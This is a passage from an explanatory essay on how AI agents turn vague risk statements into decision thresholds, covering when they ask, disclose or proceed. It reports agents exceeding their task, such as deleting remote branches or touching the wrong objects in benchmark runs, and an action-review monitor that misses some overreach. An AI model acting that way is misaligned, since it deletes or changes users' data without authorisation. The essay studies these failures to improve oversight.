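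The models may also treat the answer as more exact than it is. The correlation between people's 2007 and 2009 answers was *ρ* = 0.47, and facts such as age and wealth predicted a share *R*² = 0.21 of the variation in the answers. The standard correction for an unreliable measurement multiplies the part of an answer that those facts don't predict by

*λ* = (*ρ* − *R*²)/(1 − *R*²) = 0.26/0.79 ≈ 0.33.

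A change of one level in the answer should therefore move an adviser's estimate of the client's attitude by about a third of a level. By this standard, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times too much. That multiple depends on how much of the change in people's answers was noise, which is uncertain because the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two surveys. It also assumes that a model told the answers are very reliable treats them as it would a perfect measurement. The measured movements of 24 to 35 points don't depend on either assumption.

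The researchers then added one line to the prompt, warning that answers to the risk question were unreliable. For clients unwilling to take any risk, the average recommendation rose from 4% stocks to 22%. A similar line in a product's hidden instructions could change how the product interprets a risk statement without the client seeing any difference in the conversation.

In April 2026, Ross and Lo examined how much the risk answer matters compared with everything else about a client. They gave GPT-4o and three GPT-5.4 models 1,000 invented clients and fitted a simpler statistical model to predict the resulting portfolios. Risk tolerance accounted for between 53.5% and 88.2% of the weight in predicting the share held in equities, with the highest figure for GPT-4o. These weights describe the statistical model, not the inner workings of the GPT models. Even so, the allocation seems to have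 depended heavily on a single label, and less on age, income and savings.

*PORTBENCH* (Zhao, Chen and Su, 2026) found a much weaker response when models built portfolios in several steps. It tested ten models, all from Chinese developers, with conservative, balanced and aggressive investor profiles. The limit on equities and cryptocurrency combined was 40% for conservative investors and 90% for aggressive ones, but the models' exposure differed by only 17.5 percentage points between the two. That gap alone is not an error, because a portfolio can stay well below its limit. But conservative portfolios also had to hold at least 40% in bonds and cash, and nine of the ten models failed to meet both limits in every one of their 11 monthly decisions for 2024.

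The design of the system probably explains much of this. The investor profile appeared in the prompts for interpreting the market and choosing what to buy or sell, but not in the prompt for setting the portfolio weights. The step that determined the client's exposure therefore had only indirect information about their limits. The same model could follow a risk statement closely in a single answer and largely lose it over several steps, so a tester needs to audit the whole product as well as the model.

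### Why one conversation is not enough

An ordinary user can't reconstruct a threshold from a single conversation. If every file the agent deleted had at most a 2% chance of being useful later and every file it kept had at least a 30% chance, any threshold between 2% and 30% fits. The user also doesn't know those chances.

The user also can't see what the agent would have done with different words. As Bakshi and colleagues point out, clients can't tell that the neighbouring answer would have changed their allocation by 20 points. Asking again in the same chat doesn't solve this, because the model also responds to the earlier exchange. Reading the advice more carefully doesn't solve it either. Ross and Lo found that heavy reliance on one label shows up only across many clients, while each recommendation can look reasonable by itself.

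A determined user could estimate the threshold by trying different wordings on a folder of dummy files in new sessions, though a stored profile might carry over between sessions. Developers are much better placed to do this. The main audit and robustness checks by Bakshi and colleagues took 47,264 requests and cost about $98.

### When written reasoning reveals the threshold

An agent's written reasoning is most informative when a number in it controls the action. If the agent writes that it will treat "small" as under 5% and then runs a script that deletes only files it rated below 0.05, a tester can confirm the connection by reading the code. But the agent still supplies the ratings, so it can rate a doubtful file at 4% and delete it without breaking its written rule.

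Reasoning is weaker evidence when the agent decides file by file, because it may not apply the rule it wrote. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) addresses a related problem, agents that don't act on their own safety judgements. Explanations can also be accurate but incomplete. When Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to change an allocation in Tabach's experiment, it usually pointed out that the three allocations had to add up to 100%. That constraint applied in every run, so it can't explain why the model nearly always acted on "drastically" and almost never on "dramatically". A model can likewise cite a client's age and income in a financial rationale even if changing them would barely alter the portfolio.

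An explanation that the agent gives only after the user asks is even weaker evidence, since it can't have guided the deletions. If the agent wrote its reasoning beforehand, a developer with access to it can test it directly by changing "under 5%" to "under 1%" and letting the agent continue. If the agent still deletes files that have a 4% chance of being needed, it wasn't using the written number to decide.

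## Deciding whether to ask, state the reading or simply proceed

An agent has to interpret a phrase like "a small risk" in the middle of a job, usually while the user is busy with something else. It can ask what the phrase means, proceed and say which reading it used, or proceed and say nothing. The right choice depends less on how vague the phrase is than on whether different readings would change what happens to any file.

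### Running the decision across the plausible range

The agent can check this by making the decision at both the lowest and highest plausible thresholds and comparing the results.

Suppose the folder holds 40 files, and a reasonable listener could take "a small risk" to mean anything from 1% to 10%. For 25 files, the chance that the user will need each one is under 1%, so the agent would delete them at either threshold. For another 6, the chance is above 10%, so it would keep them at either threshold. The other 9 each have a 3% chance, so the agent would keep them at a threshold of 1% and delete them at 10%. The agent only needs to check these two thresholds, because any file it would delete at 1% it would also delete at every higher threshold.

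The agent therefore has to choose between readings of the risk statement for only 9 of the 40 files, the ones at 3%.

The result depends heavily on the range. An agent that assumed 4% to 6% would find no files in doubt and delete all 9. A range as wide as the Cambridge interviewees' answers about cancer risk could put many more files in doubt. Someone has to decide which readings are reasonable, and a developer can at least do that in advance and write it down.

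An agent that can't tell a 0.8% chance from a 1.2% chance should also treat files near the ends of the range as doubtful. The test also has to cover anything else the user left open, such as whether the risk limit applies to each file or to the whole group. If the 25 "safe" files each have a 0.5% chance of being needed, the chance that at least one is needed is about 12%, assuming independence.

### What an answer is worth

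For the 9 doubtful files, the agent can estimate the benefit of asking a question. One unit is the benefit of clearing a file that the user will never need. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a lost file does this user 19 units of harm, which gives a 5% threshold under the *b*/(*b* + *L*) rule, and a 30% chance that it does 99 units of harm, which gives a 1% threshold.

If a loss costs 19 units, deleting one of these files gains 0.97 − 0.03 × 19 = 0.40 units on average, or 3.6 for all nine. If it costs 99, deleting one file changes the total by 0.97 − 0.03 × 99 = −2 units, or −18 for all nine. Writing *c* for the cost of a question gives these totals:

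| What the agent does with the 9 files | If a loss costs 19 (70%) | If a loss costs 99 (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes them, silently using 5% | 3.6 | −18 | −2.88 |
| Keeps them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks, then does what the user wants | 3.6 − *c* | −*c* | 2.52 − *c* |

The 5% reading is right seven times in ten, but simply proceeding with it is the worst of the three options unless asking the user would be very burdensome. This is because a wrong guess does five times as much harm as a right guess does good.

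Asking is better than keeping the files only if the nuisance of the interruption is below 2.52 units, about the same as leaving two or three useless files on the disk. Many users would find the interruption worse than that. With 90 such files instead of 9, a single question would be worth 25.2 units before subtracting the nuisance of the interruption. The agent should therefore ask once about the whole group, if it asks at all.

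An agent that averages the two readings instead of asking should average their losses rather than their thresholds. The average loss is 0.7 × 19 + 0.3 × 99 = 43 units, which gives a threshold of 1/44, or about 2.3%, and the agent correctly keeps the files. Averaging the thresholds gives 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 1% = 3.8%, so the agent would delete the files and lose 2.88 units in expectation.

The two averages differ because a seemingly small drop in the threshold, from 5% to 1%, corresponds to a rise in the loss from 19 units to 99. With the benefit fixed at one unit, the threshold for a loss of *L* units is 1/(1 + *L*), which is convex in *L*. The average of several thresholds is therefore never lower than the threshold for the average loss, so an agent that averages thresholds will tend to delete too much.

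That conclusion assumes the agent is unsure about the harm. Suppose instead that it knows a lost file does 99 units of harm but doesn't know whether the user values a clearance at 1 unit or at 5.2. The two possible thresholds are still 1% and 5%, but the correct combined threshold is now about 3.8%, so the agent should delete the files. An agent that records only "probably 5%, possibly 1%" can't tell which case it is in.

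### Acting, asking and doing less

Software designers have weighed asking the user against acting or waiting since at least the 1990s. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. When the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. When it was in the middle range, LookOut asked the user, and when it was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Horvitz derived the two thresholds by comparing the expected utility of each option.

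The same method works for the 9 files. Let *q* be the probability that a loss does this user 19 units of harm rather than 99. Keeping the files is worth 0, asking is worth 3.6*q* − *c*, and deleting is worth 3.6*q* − 18(1 − *q*). Asking is better than keeping when *q* is above *c*/3.6, and deleting is better than asking when *q* is above 1 − *c*/18.

If asking a question carries a penalty of one unit, the agent should keep the files when *q* is below 28%, ask between 28% and 94%, and delete without asking above 94%. The middle band shrinks as the penalty rises and disappears at 3 units. At that penalty or higher, the agent should delete when *q* is above 83% and otherwise keep. These boundaries apply to how sure the agent must be about the user's wishes, whereas the 1% and 5% thresholds apply to the chance that the user will need a file.

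LookOut let users set the utilities or set the two boundaries directly. Horvitz pointed out that anyone who sets a boundary directly implicitly assumes a set of utilities.

Another of Horvitz's principles is that a system should do less when it is unsure, but do it correctly. This suits the file-clearing agent better than asking a question. If LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the user the relevant week instead of guessing a date. The agent can likewise delete the 25 clear cases, leave the 9 doubtful files alone and mention them in its final message. It doesn't have to stop for an answer, and a user who wants those files deleted can reply. If only half of such users reply, the message is still worth 1.26 units, less the small effort of reading it and replying.

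Doing less works here because keeping a file does little harm, but in other jobs waiting is also risky. A trading agent that holds a falling stock while it waits for an answer exposes the customer to a loss, so its "do nothing" row would not contain zeros.

The agent may not need to wait for an answer if it can undo its action. For example, moving the 9 files to a recycle bin for a month may be acceptable under every plausible reading of the user's risk statement. But the agent still has to tell the user about the move before the month is up.

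### The case for saying nothing

People often delegate a job so they can stop thinking about it, which they can't do if the assistant keeps asking questions. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *LHAW*, a Scale AI study of long tasks with missing information, that a question breaks the user's concentration and delays the work until they answer. Too many questions also wear down the user's trust.

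Asking the user may not produce a good answer. If the user has no settled threshold and just names a round number, the agent will treat that number as a considered limit.

Many gaps make no difference to the result, as with the 31 files. Pu and colleagues call a gap "benign" when agents reliably fill it and succeed at the task. But of the 233 incomplete versions they tested of tasks from a simulated software company, only 15 were benign, and in 146 the agents failed every time. The researchers deliberately removed details that looked both important and hard to guess, so these figures overstate how often gaps matter. Still, an agent shouldn't assume that a gap is harmless without checking.

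Users may also approve whatever an agent puts in front of them. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of permission prompts. The figure comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which gives it when explaining "approval fatigue", the tendency to stop paying close attention after many prompts. Anthropic doesn't claim there that users left the prompts unread, and an approval rate couldn't show that, since most of the commands may have been harmless.

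Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) provides better evidence and also puts the approval rate at 97%. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had none of their own work at stake, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the decline within sessions is consistent with fatigue.

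Asking about the 9 files is less valuable when users approve without paying attention. If a fraction *r* of users say yes regardless of what they want, asking is worth 2.52 − 5.4*r* − *c*. The benefit is gone when *r* reaches 47%. At 86%, the share of testers who let the dangerous command through, asking loses about 2.1 units even if the question is no burden (*c* = 0), so the agent would do better to keep the files.

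People do push back on some questions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. The plans may be wrong more often, but they also give the user something to disagree with. A single question that lists nine named files looks more like a plan than like one of many prompts to run a command.

Most of these arguments count against interrupting users, but only weakly against informing them. Stating an assumption in the final message doesn't delay the work or require an answer. It does take attention, though, and people will skim a message that lists every assumption. The range test helps here too, because the agent can leave out assumptions that made no difference.

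Under this policy, the agent handles the folder's 31 clear cases without comment. For the other 9, it takes the cautious or reversible course and states its reading. It asks only when waiting would cause problems or a mistake would be permanent, and when enough is at stake to justify the interruption.

### When coding agents ask and when they guess

Ji and colleagues tested how agents handle a similar choice using UnderspecBench, a benchmark published in July 2026. It has 69 families of software-operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release. Each family has 32 versions of the instruction, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The versions differ in how clearly they state the intended action, how precisely they identify its target, and whether the action affects a contained system or a shared one where mistakes spread. The environment and the correct action stay the same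 within each family.

The researchers ran five combinations of model and agent software, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, and let the agents act without confirmation. None of these models is among the strongest now available. The benchmark doesn't vary how much risk the user accepts, so it is evidence about similar behaviour rather than about risk statements.

Agents asked more often as the target became less certain. Vague intent had a less regular effect. Haiku in Claude Code asked a question in 30.2% of runs at the clearest level, then 33.9%, 63.1%, and 49.6% at the vaguest. Signs that a mistake could do wide damage hardly mattered. Across all five combinations, the agents acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones.

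Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent an obvious question, such as which of three branches the user means, while vague intent and warnings about damage don't point to a specific missing fact. If they are right, agents may be especially unlikely to ask about risk statements, because "a small risk is fine" reads like a complete instruction. A range test would give the agent a specific question to ask about nine particular files.

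The agents did much worse when they guessed. They did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs when the target was fully identified, but in only 8.6% when the descriptions of it were vaguest.

Across the five combinations, 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs in the paper crossed at least one boundary, by touching the wrong object or doing more than the task required. The abstract gives 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but the introduction gives that range as a share of only the runs in which the agent acted. The metrics support the introduction. By the paper's definitions, every run with an action either succeeds safely or crosses a boundary. For Codex-5.1-mini in OpenAI's Codex software, 15.5% of all runs succeeded safely and 32.6% crossed a boundary, so the share of runs with an action that crossed one is 32.6/(15.5 + 32.6), or 67.8%.

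Whether an agent asks depends on the model and the software around it. Haiku asked in 38.3% of runs in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and 44.5% in Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode asked in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model a dedicated tool for it. Developers may therefore be able to get an agent to ask more often without changing the model.

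### Choosing which questions to ask

Asking more questions helps only if they are the right ones. In the study by Pu and colleagues, giving GPT-5.2 a tool to question a simulated user raised its success rate from 44.7% to 68.4% on one set of tasks that each lacked a single detail. But GPT-5.2 asked too often, while Google's Gemini models asked too rarely. In a test with Gemini 3 Flash, vague wording such as "an appropriate color", which is similar to a vague risk statement, often led the model to make confident wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the detail entirely could make the gap easier to notice.

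Several methods from 2026 try to improve this choice. In one, described in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026), the agent reports both its confidence in the next action and its uncertainty about the request at each step. It asks when that uncertainty passes a set level, which is another threshold the user never sees. Separating the two numbers matters for risk because an agent can be sure that a file has a 3% chance of being needed and still not know whether 3% is acceptable. The method was tested on household tasks in which half of the instructions were incomplete, using a combined score for asking when necessary and only when necessary. Averaged across five models, it scored 73% higher than a method using a single confidence number.

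Other researchers train models to ask questions with high information gain, whose answers should greatly reduce uncertainty about what the user wants. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward a small model according to how much the user's answer raises the probability it assigns to the user's true goal. On simulated customer-service tasks, adding this model to five different agents raised the success rate by 3.7% on average and added about 0.3 steps per task.

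Information gain differs from the value of an answer. In the file example, finding out whether a loss counts as 19 units or 99 removes 0.88 bits of uncertainty. It would remove just as much if the folder held only the 31 clear cases, even though the answer wouldn't change what the agent does. An agent that uses information gain should run the range test first and ask only about differences that affect an action.

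Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, train the decision to ask separately from the wording of the question. Training rewards the model for asking about an ambiguous query and penalizes it for asking about a clear one or staying silent about an ambiguous one. On questions about financial tables, the larger of their two models asked about 87% of ambiguous queries and 26% of clear ones. Only 16% of the queries in that data set were ambiguous, so roughly three in five of the model's questions were unnecessary. In a real product, that many unnecessary questions would encourage users to stop reading them.

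A separate check on the agent's actions can also catch an unjustified reading. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) presents ProvenanceGuard, which examines each tool call before it runs. It checks whether the tool fits the task, whether the call's settings can be traced to the request or to earlier results, and whether the context supports only one interpretation of the request. The last check is close to a range test. The check on settings is also relevant, because a value of 0.05 can't be traced to "a small risk is fine".

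On a benchmark of agent safety, a model simply asked to judge actions that departed from the user's intent had an error rate of 44.3%, which ProvenanceGuard reduced to 2.1%. On a set of office tasks, the rate fell from 32.4% to 18.7%. These results cover all three checks together, and She and colleagues did not report a test on risk statements. If the agent applied a threshold file by file without passing it to a tool, this check would have no number to trace.

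### What developers' rules say about assumptions

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives an example much like this one, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". Checking for sensitivity is in effect a range test without numbers, while "as appropriate" leaves the model to judge how much a question would burden the user.

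OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that models working as agents should fill in details themselves while carefully controlling side effects. OpenAI revised the Spec on 18 August 2026. The main changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) include guidance on false or unsupported premises, but not on when to ask about an unclear instruction.

Anthropic has published stricter rules for auto mode, which its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced in March. In this mode, a second model reviews actions that could do damage and treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In Anthropic's example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only local ones. Under the new rules, the reviewer should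 block that deletion because the request was vague and the action irreversible. By the same logic, "a small risk is fine" wouldn't authorise a 5% threshold for permanent deletions.

The reviewer sometimes misapplies the rule. In a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, it let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. That mistake is easy to make with a risk statement, because the user has consented to some risk but how much is unclear.

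## Stating the reading so that the user can correct it

An agent that doesn't stop to ask can still avoid a hidden commitment by telling the user which number it chose. The user has to be able to tell whether the number is wrong and correct it, so mentioning "5%" isn't enough. A usable disclosure contains the user's own words, the number the agent took them to mean, the scope of that number, how it affected two or three actual cases, and a way to change it.

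Suppose the agent applies a 5% threshold to the folder of 40 files. It clears the 25 safest files and the 9 doubtful ones, and keeps the other 6. A poor message would be:

> All done! I cleared 34 low-risk files and kept 6.

"Low-risk" is as vague as "small", and nothing here tells the user that the agent drew a line. A better message includes the line:

> I cleared 34 files that had less than a 5% chance of being needed and kept 6.

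A user who had 1% in mind could now object, provided they realised that the agent had chosen the 5%. They still wouldn't know its scope, the period it covered or which files a different number would have saved. A good message fills those gaps:

> You said "a small risk of losing something is fine". I took that to mean I could clear any file that you had up to about a 1 in 20 chance of needing in the next year. That's my guess, and you may have meant something stricter. I cleared 34 of the 40 files. Of these, 25, such as old installers, were far below the limit. The other 9, including survey-draft-2.docx, each had about a 3 in 100 chance of being needed, so I put them in the recycle bin for 30 days. I kept 6 files, including lease-2024.pdf. There's about a 1 in 3 chance that you'll need at least one of the 34. If that's too much, you can reply "stricter" and I'll restore the 9 files, which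 lowers the chance to about 1 in 8.

Quoting the user shows that the number is an interpretation, not a fact about the files. Naming files helps people who can't say whether they would accept a 3% risk but know whether they would miss a survey draft. At least one example should be close to the threshold, because old installers alone would make almost any threshold look sensible.

The total of 1 in 3 may change the user's mind more than anything else in the message. It assumes independence and a 0.5% risk for each of the 25 safest files, which gives 1 − 0.995²⁵ × 0.97⁹, or about 33%.

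The one-word reply works only while the agent can restore the 9 files, so the agent would have to send the message before a permanent deletion.

### Why a log doesn't disclose the rule

A log shows which files the agent deleted, but the rule the agent followed also covers the files it kept and the ones it will handle next week. A user could read 34 notices like "Deleted survey-draft-2.docx" without learning the 3% estimate or the 5% limit. The messages Robinhood sends after each trade also leave out the rule behind the trade.

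Users also miss assumptions that a log does contain. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, an experimental web-browsing agent that displays each of its steps. One task was to work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a youth price that it couldn't find, and only three of those users noticed.

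For the aquarium, where claiming residents' prices meant ticking a box, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. Only two participants noticed. For the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists every price on one page, the agent consistently assumed that the user was a resident. It seems to have taken the easiest option each time, but a user reading either log alone would have seen only an ordinary price.

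### What happened when investment firms used vague labels

Investment advisers have long had to turn a client's words about risk into a decision. They often put the client in a category such as "cautious" or "balanced" and choose investments to match. In 2011 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, examined how well this worked. Its evidence concerns people's actual statements about risk, though human advisers and questionnaires interpreted them.

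The FSA's *Assessing suitability* (2011) covers 366 client files that the regulator had judged unsuitable between March 2008 and September 2010. In 199 of them, the investments didn't match the client's attitude to risk. The files weren't a representative sample, since some of the reviews targeted higher-risk firms. Unclear labels were only one of several possible causes of the mismatches.

Some of the labels were hardly more precise than "a small risk". One firm said that several categories with different levels of risk suited a client willing to take "reasonable risk". Another used words like "steady" for portfolios that could consist mostly of volatile investments. The FSA worried that clients would think a word like "some" meant only a limited part of their money was exposed. A third firm's own research found that its clients thought shares were riskier than the word "cautious" had led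 them to expect.

Replacing the label with a number didn't necessarily help. One firm asked clients to choose a number from 1 to 10 but described only the two ends, as low and high risk. The FSA objected that the client and the firm might interpret the same number differently. By that standard, a user learns very little from seeing "risk level: 3" on an agent's settings page.

Nine of the 11 risk-profiling tools that the FSA reviewed could produce a wrong result in some circumstances. One firm's questionnaire scored the answer "neither yes or no" as a middling attitude to risk, so clients who hadn't understood the questions could end up with a medium-risk profile. When firms combined tools, one tool's "cautious" client and another tool's "cautious" portfolio could rest on different assumptions. The same mismatch could arise in an agent if one component interprets the risk statement and another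 selects the files.

Even a fairly clear description of risk didn't guarantee a matching investment. One client's risk category specified "a very small part in higher risk funds", but the firm advised putting more than half the money into emerging markets. The FSA's *Wealth management review*, a June 2011 letter to chief executives, reported on 16 wealth managers. In 67% of the files, the portfolio was inconsistent with the client's recorded attitude to risk, the client's objectives or the firm's own model portfolios. In 79%, there was either a high risk of unsuitability or too little information to tell. An AI agent can fail in the same way by stating a 5% limit and then exceeding it.

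The FSA also described good practice. One firm treated its tool's result as provisional, discussed it with the client, and recorded whether it was right and why. Another tracked how many clients ended up in a different category from the one the tool had suggested. An agent's developer could likewise count how often users change the stated reading, and in which direction. If nearly everyone who changes it asks for a stricter limit, the default is probably too loose. The FSA didn't measure how much either firm's practice reduced unsuitable advice.

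### Interfaces that let the user move the line

Software that turns a vague word into a visible, adjustable setting has existed for at least a decade. Much of it comes from data visualisation, where a wrong reading usually results in nothing worse than a misleading chart. *DataTone* (Gao, Dontcheva and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that drew charts from typed requests. A user who asked for medals in "hockey and skating" got a chart at once, along with lists for choosing ice hockey over field hockey or speed skating over figure skating. Fourteen of 16 people preferred it to IBM's Watson Analytics, which made users choose from suggested questions. Participants said they worried less about their wording because they could correct the result. The test compared whole products, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the lists.

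*Eviza* (Setlur, Battersby and colleagues, 2016) extended the idea to quantities. Given the request "find large earthquakes near California", it set "large" to magnitude 5 and above and "near" to within 100 miles, then displayed a slider for each. The 5 came from a reference source that calls such earthquakes "moderate", so some users might well have disagreed with it, but they could change it with the slider. *Sentifiers* (Setlur and Kumar, 2020) applied a similar method to more subjective words, such as "unsafe", which became a filter for magnitude 6 and above. It displayed its reading as text that the user could edit.

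An assistant can highlight the items that match its reading instead of filtering out the rest. *Toward Interface Defaults for Vague Modifiers in Natural Language Interfaces* (Hearst, 2019) compares four bar-chart views for questions with words like "expensive". In most cases, the 274 participants preferred a view that highlighted the top items. Highlighting can leave the other items visible, so the user can see what fell just short. A file-clearing agent could list all 40 files, mark the ones it would delete, and let the user change the cutoff.

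These programs also remembered corrections. If an Eviza user lowered "large" to magnitude 4 and then asked "how about Texas?", the setting stayed at 4. Some of the 12 people who tested the program liked that it remembered earlier requests, while others were surprised that these still applied. If a user left a default unchanged, DataTone treated that as weak agreement. This does little harm with charts, but an agent that did the same with risk would count a user who never noticed the 5% as approving it again after every job. The firm that scored "neither yes or no" as a medium appetite for risk made much the same mistake.

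*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) applies the approach to language models by turning preferences in a prompt into controls and showing how each one changes the output. The output is text rather than an agent's actions. For agents, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions beside the log. Users could inspect the assumptions but not change them. Three of the 12 participants disagreed with assumptions they saw, and three asked for a way to edit the requirements and assumptions and have the agent act on the changes.

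Neither design was made for risk limits. A slider for a risk limit would also have to control what the agent does. A developer can ensure this by having the agent rate every file first and then having ordinary code compare the ratings with the threshold.

### Finding out what limit the user wants

A user who replies "stricter" tells the agent that its reading was wrong but not what the right one is. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, compares several ways of learning people's attitudes to risk. Most of its evidence comes from surveys and experiments with gambles, not from people instructing agents.

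Asking for a percentage is quick and gives the agent a number it can use. But, as in the Cambridge interviews, the answer may be a round number that the user can't explain. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that people judge probabilities poorly in complex situations, so broad questions may work better than precise ones. They cite a survey of about 22,000 people in Germany, in which simply asking them how willing they were to take risks gave a fairly reliable measure of their general tendency to do so. The answers also predicted choices in experiments with real money.

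However, a person's general willingness to take risks doesn't fully predict their willingness in a specific area. In the same research, a single underlying trait explained about 60% of the variation in people's willingness to take risks in areas such as driving, health and money. Someone who happily arrives late at the airport may be very careful with a pension or family photographs.

Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a question on a scale from 0 to 10 and using the answer to place the user in one of five broad classes, each with an example. An answer of 0 or 1 groups the user with people who arrive six hours before an international flight, and a 9 or 10 with people who arrive one hour before. The examples partly address the FSA's objection to a bare scale because they give the user and the system a shared reference point. Clatterbuck and colleagues expect such classes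 to work better than learning alone, but they haven't tested this. A file-clearing agent would also need examples about files.

Another method is to ask people to choose between gambles. In each row of a "multiple price list", they choose a safer or a riskier gamble, and the row where they switch indicates their attitude to risk. The list is tiring to complete, and its order and range can influence the answers. Different methods even rank the same people differently by how cautious they are. People also take more risk with imaginary money than with real money. For these reasons, Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against relying on hypothetical gambles and recommend questions that resemble the actual decision.

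The file-clearing agent can easily follow that advice because it has real files to ask about. Suppose the user would delete a file with a 3% chance of being needed but keep one with a 7% chance. These answers narrow the plausible range for their threshold from 1–10% to 3–7%. But the user may have kept the second file because they know they will need it on Friday, which corrects the agent's estimate for that file without revealing anything about their threshold. The agent should therefore ask for the user's reasons before it changes the limit.

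An agent can also learn by watching what the user does, which takes no effort from the user and reflects real choices. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that such records often leave out the options a person rejected, and that a system may read meaning into a choice that had none. For example, if the user restores a file that the agent gave a 3% chance of being needed, that doesn't show 3% was too high a risk, because about 3 in every 100 such files will be needed even if the estimates are right. If users restore 20 in every 100, the estimates are probably too low. Restorations are therefore better for checking the agent's estimates than for learning how much risk the user will accept.

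For a single folder, asking the user about two or three real files probably gives the agent more useful information than asking for a percentage. For many jobs, a broad class makes more sense as a starting point, provided the agent keeps separate classes for files, money and anything else it handles.

### Whether disclosure improves the result

Stating an assumption doesn't guarantee a better outcome. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (October 2026), Wen, Dong and colleagues introduced Underspec-DR, a test of how research agents handle questions with missing details. They removed the scope, technical terms or the user's preferences from existing questions, or all three at once, and gave the results to DR Tulu-8B, Tongyi-DR and GPT-5.4 with search tools. None of the questions concerned acceptable risk, so the test is evidence only about similar behaviour.

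With all three kinds of detail removed, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing in 48% to 93% of runs, depending on the agent and the set of questions. When an agent did notice, it usually stated an assumption and carried on. The cited sources supported the answers about as well as they did before the details were removed, but the answers often addressed a different question. One question was about a drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu's answer shifted towards bleeding in the lungs.

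Runs that stated an assumption lost more quality than unaware runs in three of the four conditions. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice mainly the more serious gaps, while the gaps they miss may be mild enough to fill with a plausible guess. The two groups of runs involved different questions, so the result doesn't show that stating an assumption did harm. The scoring also compared each answer with the requirements of the complete question, and no user read the assumptions and corrected them. An answer therefore earned no credit for stating an assumption clearly enough that a user could have corrected it in one reply.

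Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested disclosure with real users, and their results are more worrying. Twelve participants judged whether an agent's answers were right, sometimes with the ordinary log and sometimes with a log that also listed requirements and assumptions. The additions cut the average time to identify a wrong answer from 271 to 230 seconds, but accuracy barely changed, at 77% compared with 73%. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the additions and 3.6 without. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements contributed to the higher confidence.

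Twelve people are too few to rule out a real gain or loss in accuracy. The task was also harder than checking a risk reading, because participants had to investigate facts about the world, while a user who sees "1 in 20" only has to decide whether it is what they want. Disclosure may work better for risk readings, but a message that looks thorough could still make users too confident in a reading they haven't considered.

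A stated reading can also influence the user's answer, which is meant to check it. The FSA criticised descriptions such as "you are a sensible investor" and labels such as "realistic" because clients might accept them for sounding flattering. An agent that reports using "a sensible 5% limit" would create the same problem. Even a plain 5% can pull the user's answer towards it through anchoring. An agent that asks before acting can reduce this effect by asking about named files before giving its number. An agent writing a final message has already used the number, so leaving it out would only hide that choice from the user again.

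### Why the number is still worth giving

If an agent describes a few cases without giving the number, the user has to guess how it will treat every other file. Numbers can also carry information that words lose. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) analysed 888,328 forecasts of world events. Accuracy consistently fell when the forecasts were rounded to the broad categories that common verbal expressions imply. That supports using numbers for the chance that the user will need a file, which later events can confirm or contradict. It offers less support for a precise limit, because no later event shows whether the user meant 5%. This is a good reason to write "about 1 in 20" rather than "4.8%".

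The best argument for stating the limit is that the agent no longer has to guess it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes that tests of language models specify how confident a model should be before it answers. The model then doesn't have to infer how cautious to be. If the target is *t*, a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and "I don't know" earns nothing. At a target of 95%, a wrong answer loses 19 points, which is the same 19-to-1 ratio that a 5% threshold implies for the files.

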